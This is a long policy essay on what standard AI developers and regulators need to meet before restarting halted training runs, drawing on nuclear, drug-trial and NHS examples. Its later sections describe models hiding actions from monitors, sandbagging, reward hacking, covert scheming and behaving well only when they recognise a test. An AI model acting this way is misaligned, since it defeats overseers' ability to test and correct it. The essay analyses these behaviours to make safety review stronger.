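Work that the test does not cover may also suffer. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. According to a parliamentary committee, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. An operator that moves its best engineers onto the fault named in the restart letter might neglect maintenance elsewhere, and the regulator has no reason to check under a cause-specific remedy.

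### Gaming a complete standard

Full relicensing makes it harder to leave out an awkward subject, but the operator has to submit far more evidence, and reviewers cannot check all of it equally well. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In some records, this produced a spike at eight minutes, where accurate times would have tailed off gradually.

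Chubu's falsification of data at Hamaoka was more sophisticated. The company had asked a contractor to pick favourable data from a pool of more than 1,000, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). The NRA's staff said that Chubu also rewrote records after the agency began questioning it in May 2025, affecting 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. In 2023, the NRA had considered the company's ground motion "generally appropriate", Nuclear Engineering International reports. Years of expert review missed the fraud, but an auditor with no knowledge of seismology might have found it by asking the contractor how much data it had produced.

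A long list of requirements can also encourage box-ticking. Bevan and Hood describe a "threshold effect", in which organisations work to reach a target but have little reason to exceed it. They report that ambulance services aimed for the required 75% and no more. An operator that has raised its seawall to the approved height likewise has little reason to build it higher. Sendai received a rare reward for doing more than required when the NRA moved it to the front of the queue.

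Using many targets also does not guarantee a thorough assessment. A study of adult critical care found no relationship between a hospital's NHS rating, which was based on roughly 50 targets, and the quality of its treatment. A hospital with the highest rating could have a dangerously poor department that none of the targets covered.

Operators can also try to change the standard. Bevan and Hood note that organisations may game the target-setting process to get undemanding targets. The danger is greater with a complete standard, because every operator in the industry benefits if the regulator relaxes it, whereas a clinical hold letter matters mainly to one company.

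Governments may also want an easier standard. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* that Japan's government has accelerated reactor restarts as energy costs rise and it faces pressure to cut carbon emissions. This does not mean that the NRA has lowered its requirements, and it held firm on the deadline for backup facilities. But a government that has promised restarts has less reason to look hard for faults in the applications. Bevan and Hood point out that Soviet officials supervising factories often tolerated or encouraged gaming because the same production figures determined their own success.

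### Making a test harder to game

The NHS evidence does not justify abandoning tests. By March 2003 almost no patients in England were waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which did not use these ratings. Some of the English improvement may have come from gaming, but the health policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an account of Bevan's research by his university, LSE, had "no doubt" that the targets worked on waiting times. In the studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed their targets. That is too many for a regulator to ignore, but most organisations were not shown to have gamed.

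Bevan and Hood recommend making some checks unpredictable. For a restart, a regulator could publish the whole standard in advance but choose at random which calculations to repeat and which equipment to inspect. Operators would know what they had to achieve but couldn't tell which evidence they could safely neglect. This would also cost much less than repeating every calculation, and cost is the main practical objection to independent analysis at the NRA.

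They also call for routine audits of the data behind the results. Spot checks at 41 NHS organisations found reporting errors at 19, but deliberate misreporting at only three, so an audit would catch honest mistakes as well as fraud. Someone also has to confirm that the operator has fixed what the auditors found. After METR and Redwood Research found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. Reuters reported in October that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

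Inspectors can learn things in person that no data set would reveal. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where staff nearly always gave visiting inspectors a useful tip. Chubu's employees were raising concerns internally by 2019, but the NRA did not receive a tip until February 2025. Private interviews with the people doing the calculations might have exposed the fraud up to six years earlier.

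## Restart conditions in AI company policies, laws and treaty proposals

Restart conditions for advanced AI appear in company policies, a few laws and a growing number of proposals. A usable condition specifies which risks the developer must address (its scope) and how much evidence is enough (its pass mark). Most of the AI texts are vaguer than an FDA hold letter, which gives a sponsor the scope but leaves the pass mark to the reviewers' judgement.

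### OpenAI's two frameworks

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with a Critical capability until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Although "specified" literally requires only a written description, the safeguards presumably have to be working too, because the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while such a model is in development. OpenAI acted on that reading in August 2026, when it continued only the work on Astra that already met its stricter security requirements.

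OpenAI's restart condition is a cause-specific remedy. If a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI needs safeguards against cyberattacks before training resumes, but it does not have to reconsider the model's biological risks. OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as sufficient safeguards.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published the document on May 28, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

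Under OpenAI's newer framework, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if its remaining risk is within acceptable levels. The company assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. The scope of this assessment is much closer to that of full relicensing, since it covers more than the risk that first caused concern.

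OpenAI does not specify an acceptable probability of severe harm. Such harms include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but a yearly chance of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million could count as acceptable. OpenAI also calls the decision about whether a model has reached a higher tier of risk a "holistic judgment".

OpenAI is more cautious about test results, treating a model's best performance in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also counted a model as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. This makes a halt easier to begin and harder to end, because to end it the company has to rule out the capability or build safeguards for it.

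However, the framework applies to models OpenAI has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. That exception might cover the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but it might not cover a training run halted only because the model has become very capable.

After a safety incident, OpenAI investigates the root cause, scope and impact, and then works on longer-term solutions. These steps are part of an extent-of-condition review, but OpenAI does not have to finish the solutions before resuming work.

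### Safety documentation for every training run

The guidelines that OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, contain a much broader condition, under which safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Because this applies to continuing "any" run, a developer would need the documentation even if nothing had gone wrong. The test for restarting a halted run would therefore be the same as the test for continuing a healthy one.

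*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes what the documentation should cover. The first subject is how the company trains the model to behave. Staff and automated tools would check the training data, repair tasks that reward cheating, and watch for a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. The second is containment, which includes testing the sandbox and the surrounding research network with repeated attacks. The third is monitoring, which must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

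Another staff member would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to verify the documentation, and it would hold a run's leader accountable for its safety case in performance reviews.

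Among the company texts, this one comes closest to full relicensing, but only for dangers that arise during training. Its three subjects do not include misuse by customers, which is what much of the evidence OpenAI published about Astra concerns. OpenAI sets no pass mark and instead relies on several people who each have a veto. This makes it harder for a weak argument to succeed, but all of these people work for OpenAI.

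The guidelines also say that if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would carry out a plan to pause every affected run. The natural way to end that pause is to repair the broken part of the safety case. A broad test at the beginning can therefore lead to narrow tests for restarting, provided the rest of the safety case does not depend on the broken part.

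The idea of a safety case for training predates the 2026 halts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as development. The definition that Feakins and colleagues use covers only deployment. It does not fit a training run well, because training changes the system after reviewers have examined it.

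OpenAI acknowledges that the work is unfinished and that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to 卜, OpenAI was putting the guidelines into practice internally, while a framework to formalise them was still in preparation.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework, was unusually clear about when paused training could resume. If a model in pretraining became as capable as one that required a particular security standard, Anthropic was to pause training until it had put that standard in place and established that it was sufficient. This was a cause-specific remedy with a named standard, though Anthropic itself would judge whether the standard was sufficient.

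That month Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment. Under the revised policy, it would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors carried on. Under that wording, however, Anthropic could end a halt because a rival had caught up, even if it had not improved its safeguards.

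Anthropic's 2025 policy also required an "affirmative case" about misaligned models, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison published on the forum LessWrong. The company had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. This resembles a safety case limited to one kind of risk, and "acceptable" is again undefined.

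The same comparison quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, a "response plan" goes to the company's governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, for review and approval. The rule specifies who decides but not what the plan must achieve, so it is hard to classify as either restart standard. The council could demand a complete review of the model or approve a single patch.

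### The EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, those serious enough to affect society widely. The European Commission can require a provider to reduce such a risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it from that market. These powers concern the sale and use of a model more than its training.

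The restart condition is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025 to help providers comply with the Act. A company that signs it may proceed with development only if it determines that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and then conduct "another round" of identifying and analysing the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable.

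That is full relicensing in scope, and the clearest example in any AI rules already in use. Because the new round begins with identifying risks, the developer has to look again for dangers nobody had noticed, not just confirm that the new safeguards work. The process resembles Japan's reactor rules only in scope. Each AI company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides for itself whether it has met them, whereas a Japanese operator has to persuade the NRA.

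California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, has no restart condition because it does not provide for the state to halt training. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

The law gives a company's own restart conditions some legal force, since the state can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its published framework. For OpenAI, that is the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But if a framework requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", it would be hard to prove that the company had resumed development too early. This gives developers an incentive to write vague restart conditions, because precise ones make them easier to penalise.

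### Amodei's principles for legislation

On November 30, 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law based on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

- companies would assess the risks every time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents;
- government testers or licensed private ones could block releases and internal training;
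- outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks;
- a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one;
- capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models that lacked matching gains in safety and security.

Giving testers the power to block training would be the largest change, because someone outside the company would then decide whether a run could continue. A halt at a capability threshold would end once safety and security had improved enough to match the model's capabilities. When training could resume would therefore depend on how the law measured a "matching" gain, and a model's safety is much harder to score than its ability to solve problems.

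Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The new model can be used for safety and security research during that time.

Anyone with the right records could check whether Anthropic had waited 14 days. But the wait ends on schedule whether or not the company learns anything about the model, so completing it does not show that the model is safe. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once rapid self-improvement begins. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Amodei describes the period as an experiment and says it may grow longer.

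Anthropic's other conditions in November had no numerical threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. Its test for starting the delayed pretraining in January also has no numerical threshold. The company reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but a count of repairs cannot serve as a pass mark without an estimate of how many serious flaws remain.

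Amodei opposes a general pause, but he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company could apparently restart only if it no longer believed this.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

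OpenAI suggests measuring capability with *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Roughly, a model that gives the correct next word an average probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. A developer could use perplexity to tell fairly precisely when it had reached a limit. But perplexity wouldn't show whether the developer had enough safeguards to go past that limit, because a model with dangerous habits can predict text just as well as a harmless one.

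OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer could test this, for example by measuring what share of a model's planted misbehaviour the monitors catch. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

Both proposals belong to a wider discussion of "pacing", or choosing how fast AI development should go. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause, which he thinks would be a blunder if developers later had to resume from a worse position. He also complains that no one knows how pacing would work in practice. If pacing relies on thresholds, a developer would face a small version of the restart problem at each one.

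### Coordinated halts and a draft treaty

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes separate tests for stopping and resuming work. When a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work. Other developers receive a warning and pause related work. The developers then analyse the capability and put precautions in place, and they resume only if "certain safety thresholds" are reached.

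This is a cause-specific remedy that applies to a whole industry. A company might have to stop because of a result in a competitor's laboratory, much as Ohi 3 and 4 had to meet criteria based on an accident at another plant. The scheme's structure suits a measurable restart test because it separates the threshold for resuming from the one for stopping, but developers would still have to choose the values.

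In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a much broader draft international agreement. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train AI, ban some research and track AI chips to detect cheating. The restrictions would last until development could proceed without risks such as human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse.

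The draft's restart condition is as wide in scope as full relicensing, and its standard, taken literally, is stricter than in any of the earlier cases. Japan, for example, did not require reactor owners to eliminate the risk of an accident. In practice, coalition members would have to agree on how much risk to tolerate. The draft defines the halt much more precisely, by the number of calculations in a training run.

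The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland offers the draft agreement as one model for a deal. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to build superintelligence regardless, he argues that developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing to China.

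In that second case, development would restart because diplomacy had failed. The risk that justified the pause might be no smaller, but continuing the pause would no longer keep other countries from creating it. Lifland's disagreement with Amodei is largely about time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries.

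### Are the texts clearer about stopping than about resuming?

A complaint made in August 2026 was that AI policies and proposals cover at length when to stop but include almost no measurable criteria for resuming. The table lists the restart conditions.

| Text | What must be true before work continues | Standard | Measurable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Safeguards meet a Critical standard | Cause-specific | None |
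| Frontier Governance Framework | Remaining risk is acceptable | Close to full | Size of a severe harm, but not its probability |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Safety documentation passes review without a veto | Close to full, for training risks | None for the decision itself |
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | A named security standard is in place and sufficient | Cause-specific | The contents of the standard |
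| Anthropic's policy from February 2026 | The grounds for delay no longer apply | Undefined | None |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 rule | Governance bodies approve a response plan | Undefined | None |
| EU Code of Practice | A new risk assessment finds the risks acceptable | Full | Whatever criteria the company sets |
| SB 53 | No condition | None | None |
| Amodei's waiting period | The time has passed | Neither | 60 to 90 days |
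| Amodei's capability thresholds | Safety and security gains match capability | Undefined | None yet |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Enough safeguards for the next threshold | Undefined | Perplexity, for capability only |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Safety thresholds are reached | Cause-specific | Thresholds, with no values set |
| Draft treaty | Development can proceed without the listed risks | Full | None |

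The complaint is right about measurement, since the only restart condition with a number in it specifies a number of days. In February 2026, Anthropic also abandoned the condition that came closest to a concrete standard. Both Anthropic and OpenAI halted training the same year.

Many of the stopping rules are imprecise too, which weakens the contrast between stopping and resuming. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three company policies in an early edition all set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. A developer that cannot say which safeguards are sufficient cannot be sure when to stop or when to resume. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "many" well-defended systems without giving a number, and in August the company spent more than three weeks deciding whether Astra had met it.

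Several of the texts also contain requirements that do not measure safety but that an outsider could check. An auditor could confirm whether a company had repeated its risk assessment, obtained a dissent report or overridden a veto. Such evidence would have been useful when OpenAI restarted training on October 1.

The FDA's restart clause also contains undefined terms, but a drug trial's sponsor has to satisfy the FDA. Under the AI policies and laws already in force, the company that wants to resume usually decides whether the risk is acceptable, so vague wording gives it much more freedom than it would give a drug company. Amodei's proposal to let outside testers block training would change that, even if Congress never agreed on a numerical risk threshold.

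## Which standard fits a capability trigger

A developer may have spent months trying to produce the ability behind a capability trigger, whereas nobody at Davis-Besse wanted to keep the corroded reactor head. The test results that led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra in August 2026 showed large gains in agentic coding as well as in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when advanced models can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools.

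A developer in this position will probably put safeguards around the capability rather than remove it, as OpenAI did with Astra. "Fix the cause" therefore needs a new meaning before anyone can use it as a restart test.

### What the remedy has to replace

Ability alone is not enough for a model to cause harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ability from propensity, the tendency to use an ability harmfully. Proving that a model can complete a task does little to establish when it will attempt the task or whether its surroundings would let it do any damage. A developer that wants to keep the ability can still make harmful attempts rarer or make them fail.

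*Safety cases for frontier AI* describes three arguments a developer might make: that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not use its abilities that way. After a capability trigger, the developer can no longer make the first argument about the harm the trigger covers. A cause-specific remedy can then require the developer to make one of the other two arguments wherever it had relied on the first. Suppose staff let a model use a poorly isolated server because it could not hack well enough to escape. Once it can, they have to isolate the server properly or show that the model would not try to escape.

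Under this definition, the remedy is often wider than it first appears, because developers rely on a model's weaknesses in many places. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. Once it decided that Astra might have a Critical capability, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, even outside training and evaluations. The new rule covered work that had caused no trouble, but it dealt only with what Astra's cyber skills had changed.

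### The case for a narrow remedy

Full relicensing needs a complete standard, and AI developers do not have one. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* concluded that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that evaluations were still unreliable guides to what models can do and how they tend to behave. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, reviewed complaints that companies' safety policies differed too much for outsiders to compare them. A regulator could still require a developer to prove that its model was safe in every respect, but if nobody knows how to do that, the requirement is a ban of unknown length.

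Supporters of full relicensing can reply that Japan had no adequate standard in March 2011 either, and wrote one while its reactors stood idle. But the NRA could draw on decades of experience with reactors and on other countries' rules, while an AI regulator might have to wait for research that could fail. Some people would welcome an indefinite ban, but their reason is the danger of advanced AI in general, which doesn't depend on the trigger.

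A narrow remedy is also faster and gives engineers a clear goal. They can attack a sandbox, for example, and see whether it holds. Speed matters particularly after a cyber trigger, because defenders cannot use a model that stays in the laboratory. But a short halt does little to slow AI progress. Lifland reports an estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Almost all the value of such a halt must therefore come from what the developer fixes during it.

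The effect on reporting may matter more than either of these points. A developer largely decides how hard to test its own models and how to interpret an unclear result. OpenAI concluded from preliminary tests run over the previous few days that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it announced this the next day. If the announcement had meant a year of relicensing, the company would have had a strong reason to run more tests first and hope for a reassuring result. Mandatory outside testing, which Amodei has proposed, would reduce this problem, but the testers would still depend on employees to tell them about strange results between formal tests.

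### The case for a wider review

A model that gets better at hacking has usually got better at the skills behind it, such as making long plans and recovering from failed attempts. Those skills are also useful for other dangerous tasks. In the decision model set out earlier, one alarming result should therefore raise a regulator's estimate of *r*, the expected number of other serious flaws.

A cyber capability also weakens safeguards directly. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems may also find them in sandboxes, monitors and access controls, which are all software. The developer accepted those safeguards when its models were weaker, so it now has to examine them again, including the ones that guard against risks other than cyberattacks.

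This is a good reason to re-examine only the subjects connected to the trigger. An inspector would re-examine how the developer protects the model's weights, but would have little reason to repeat a study of whether the model gives bad medical advice.

Another argument for breadth is that causes in a trained model are hard to isolate. At Davis-Besse, engineers could measure the cavity and replace the head. A model's abilities arise from a vast set of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can reliably find and remove the ones responsible for hacking. The causes of bad behaviour are no clearer, as Anthropic found when it investigated its own incidents. A restart that depends on the model's good behaviour needs a correct diagnosis, although containment can work without one.

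Errors may also be irreversible. The FDA can stop a drug trial by telephone, but nobody can recall a model's weights after a thief has copied them or the model has sent them elsewhere. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) argues that stopping AI too much would do tiny harm compared with stopping it too little. She also thinks a society that paused AI would be unlikely to forget to restart it.

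Grace's second point is persuasive for AI development as a whole, which is what she is discussing. But a single company's halt can easily become permanent, as Edison's did at San Onofre. A permanent halt may be worth accepting, but only if it prevents a catastrophe, which depends partly on what other companies do.

### Rivals that keep training

If a competitor trains an equally dangerous model during a halt, the halt may do more to change who creates the danger than to prevent it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a conditional pause, in which one company stops, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if others do not follow. Irving admits that this is difficult for companies because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions.

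A conditional pause, like the one in Anthropic's revised policy, can end for reasons unrelated to safety, so a developer should say why it is restarting. A company that restarts for competitive reasons but calls the decision a safety finding has gamed the test, even if restarting was the right choice.

Competition also matters less for some risks than for others. If a model escapes from one company's training run and attacks a hospital, the attack does just as much harm whether or not another company has a similar model. Competition is therefore a weak argument against basic containment work, but a stronger one against spending a year on questions that have little to do with the run.

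How long a leading developer can halt depends on its lead. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers worries about China by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Amodei, agrees. Their view supports halts of weeks or months, but not the years that some Japanese reactors spent under review.

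### Training a model to pass the failed test

A developer that argues that its model would not misuse a capability usually relies on behavioural tests. Researchers give the model chances to misbehave and count how often it does. If the count is too high, they train the model further and test it again. A better score could mean that the model has stopped misbehaving, or that it has learned to behave when it detects signs of a test. Training can reward both equally, because both produce the same score.

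In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, in several companies' models. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason from written rules against such conduct before acting, and repeated the tests. The rate of covert actions in o4-mini fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, according to eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. The rate for o3 also fell from its initial 13%. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that rare but serious failures remained.

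The training also made the models more aware that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being tested in the models' reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. The Decoder reported that the models might therefore have improved by adapting to tests rather than by obeying the rules. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published results in *The Evaluation Differential* and concluded that awareness explained at least part of the fall in covert actions.

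Such a fall could be misleading. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 20% of all other tasks. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 10%. If it recognises 95% of them after more training, the measured rate drops to 1%, but the model still misbehaves in 20% of real tasks.

Awareness of being tested probably does not explain all of the change in o4-mini, so the training seems to have changed some real behaviour as well. The model's measured rate fell to about one twenty-ninth of the original. On the example's assumptions, awareness could account for the whole fall only if o4-mini recognised more than 96% of the tests after training. The models often recognised tests, but nothing published suggests that they did so almost every time. This estimate is less firm because researchers cannot be sure that a model always mentions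 its suspicions.

### How well models recognise tests

Models' responses often don't reveal such suspicions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with publicly available weights. A simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, with some mistakes. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model suspected a test. In the two models whose earlier training stages the researchers could also examine, the distinction was already present after pretraining and became clearer when developers fine-tuned the models on example answers.

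Commercial models can also tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones. If this trend continues, behavioural tests will be least reliable for the models most likely to set off a capability trigger.

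A model can recognise a test when asked without wondering about it unprompted, and can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that found a difference in compliance of more than 1% between test and non-test settings in only five of 25 models. It also cites a study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much the same as before. Most models may therefore not exploit what they notice, but five in 25 is too many for a regulator to assume that the model under review is harmless.

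Developers can make some tests very hard to recognise. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute set models standard coding tasks and compared the records with its staff's real use of a coding assistant. The models could do little better than guess which records came from tests. But when the institute tested whether two Anthropic models would sabotage safety research, both could distinguish those tests from real use when asked. Realistic opportunities are probably harder to create for rarer and more serious behaviour.

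Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs included suspicions of being tested too often for the results to be reliable. If a restart had depended on such an assessment, the developer could not have met the requirement even with a perfectly safe model.

Several precautions would make a pass more convincing. The developer could keep some tests away from the people who train the model, or replay tasks from real work. It could also suppress the model's internal signs that it recognises a test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend measuring the same behaviour in test-like and realistic settings. They prove that the difference between the settings cannot be recovered from an average over both, however many runs it includes, so a developer should publish the two rates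 separately.

### Models that fail on purpose

A capability trigger can be gamed in another way, because a model can sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when its developer tests whether it still has the dangerous ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that measured models' scores on a broad knowledge exam, then told the models to aim for particular levels of accuracy. Several models with private weights underperformed markedly, and models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible. Because the researchers asked for the low scores, this is evidence that models can sandbag, but not that they would do so without being told to.

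Psychologists can detect faked memory loss by asking questions with two possible answers. Someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing, so a score far below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this method to small language models. When told to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones, so the method would not have exposed them.

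A restart rule can deal with much of this by following OpenAI's practice of treating a model's best result as a lower bound on its ability. A later, lower score should therefore not end a halt by itself unless the developer can show that the first result was a mistake.

Sandbagging could also affect tests of the safeguards. Before its October restart, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own training environments. A model that held back would leave flaws unreported, and staff might take the lack of findings as a sign that the environments were secure. Human attackers and models from other companies would provide a useful check.

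### One halted run under three standards

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans a 100-day RL run. On day 60, a saved copy of the model takes control of three out of ten well-defended test networks without human help, and the developer's policy requires a halt at two. The model has not escaped or harmed anyone. The developer wants to keep the model's new skill and finish the run.

The run also has five problems that nobody has noticed. The table gives a judgement of which standard would probably reveal each one before the restart.

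| Hidden problem | Cause-specific remedy | Extent-of-condition review | Full relicensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logging service gives the model a path to the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An older research model has the same skill and weaker containment | No | Yes | Yes |
| One training task in 20 rewards cheating | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen | No | No | Yes |
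| The model behaves well only when it recognises a test | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Under a cause-specific remedy, the developer has to show that a model with this skill cannot get out. It cuts the training environment off from the internet and spends two weeks attacking it, which exposes the logging service. It also strengthens the security of the model's weights, plants simulated attacks in the training records, and shows that the monitors catch an agreed share of them. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that three to six weeks might be enough.

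This remedy depends heavily on containment and monitoring, and both can fail. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned that laboratories may need to slow down as monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). The developer also has no duty to examine its older model, which might escape the following week by the method the new controls block.

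An extent-of-condition review starts with the same work. The developer then tests its other recent models for the same skill and checks every system it had assumed a model was too weak to break into. It also studies how the run produced the skill, including whether any task rewarded the model for attacking its surroundings. That question leads reviewers to the tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic's freeze on changes to its RL environments lasted about a month, so two to four months seems realistic for the whole review. Nobody would examine the model's knowledge of pathogens, because it has no obvious connection to the networks.

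Under full relicensing, the developer has to prove its case to outside reviewers on every serious risk, including biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Six months might be enough if a complete standard already existed. Otherwise somebody would have to write one first, which took Japan more than two years for reactors. By then the model might be so far behind its competitors that the developer would abandon the run, much as Edison gave up on San Onofre.

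None of the three standards reliably catches the last problem in the table. A longer review gives researchers more time to build realistic tests, but that helps little if the model can recognise them all as tests. The developer would be safer assuming the model might misbehave and requiring the containment to hold even if it does.

The approval would also go out of date, because the model will keep changing over the remaining 40 days of training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an example in which a developer has to prepare a new safety case after a set amount of further training. Here, the developer could repeat its main tests every ten days and stop again if the model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle. It could also restart in stages. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other work.

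The extent-of-condition review looks like the best choice for this run. It takes a month or two longer than the narrow remedy, perhaps three, and finds two more problems that could cause an accident during training. The pathogen problem is extremely serious, but mainly once outsiders can use the model, so the developer could deal with it before release, much as the FDA leaves some questions for its marketing review. This reasoning fails if someone steals the weights, so the restart test has to cover their security even though the model never tried to copy them.

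### Letting the kind of trigger decide

A tiered rule would set the breadth of the review according to the kind of trigger, so the standard chosen for one run would not have to apply to every halt.

| Kind of trigger | Review before restart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fault with a known cause, confined to one place | Cause-specific remedy | Anthropic's discarded three days of training in February 2026 |
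| A dangerous capability, or a failure of unknown extent | Extent-of-condition review | Astra's possible Critical capability |
| Evidence that the tests, records or reviewers are unreliable | Full relicensing | A model that hides its abilities, or a developer that falsifies results |

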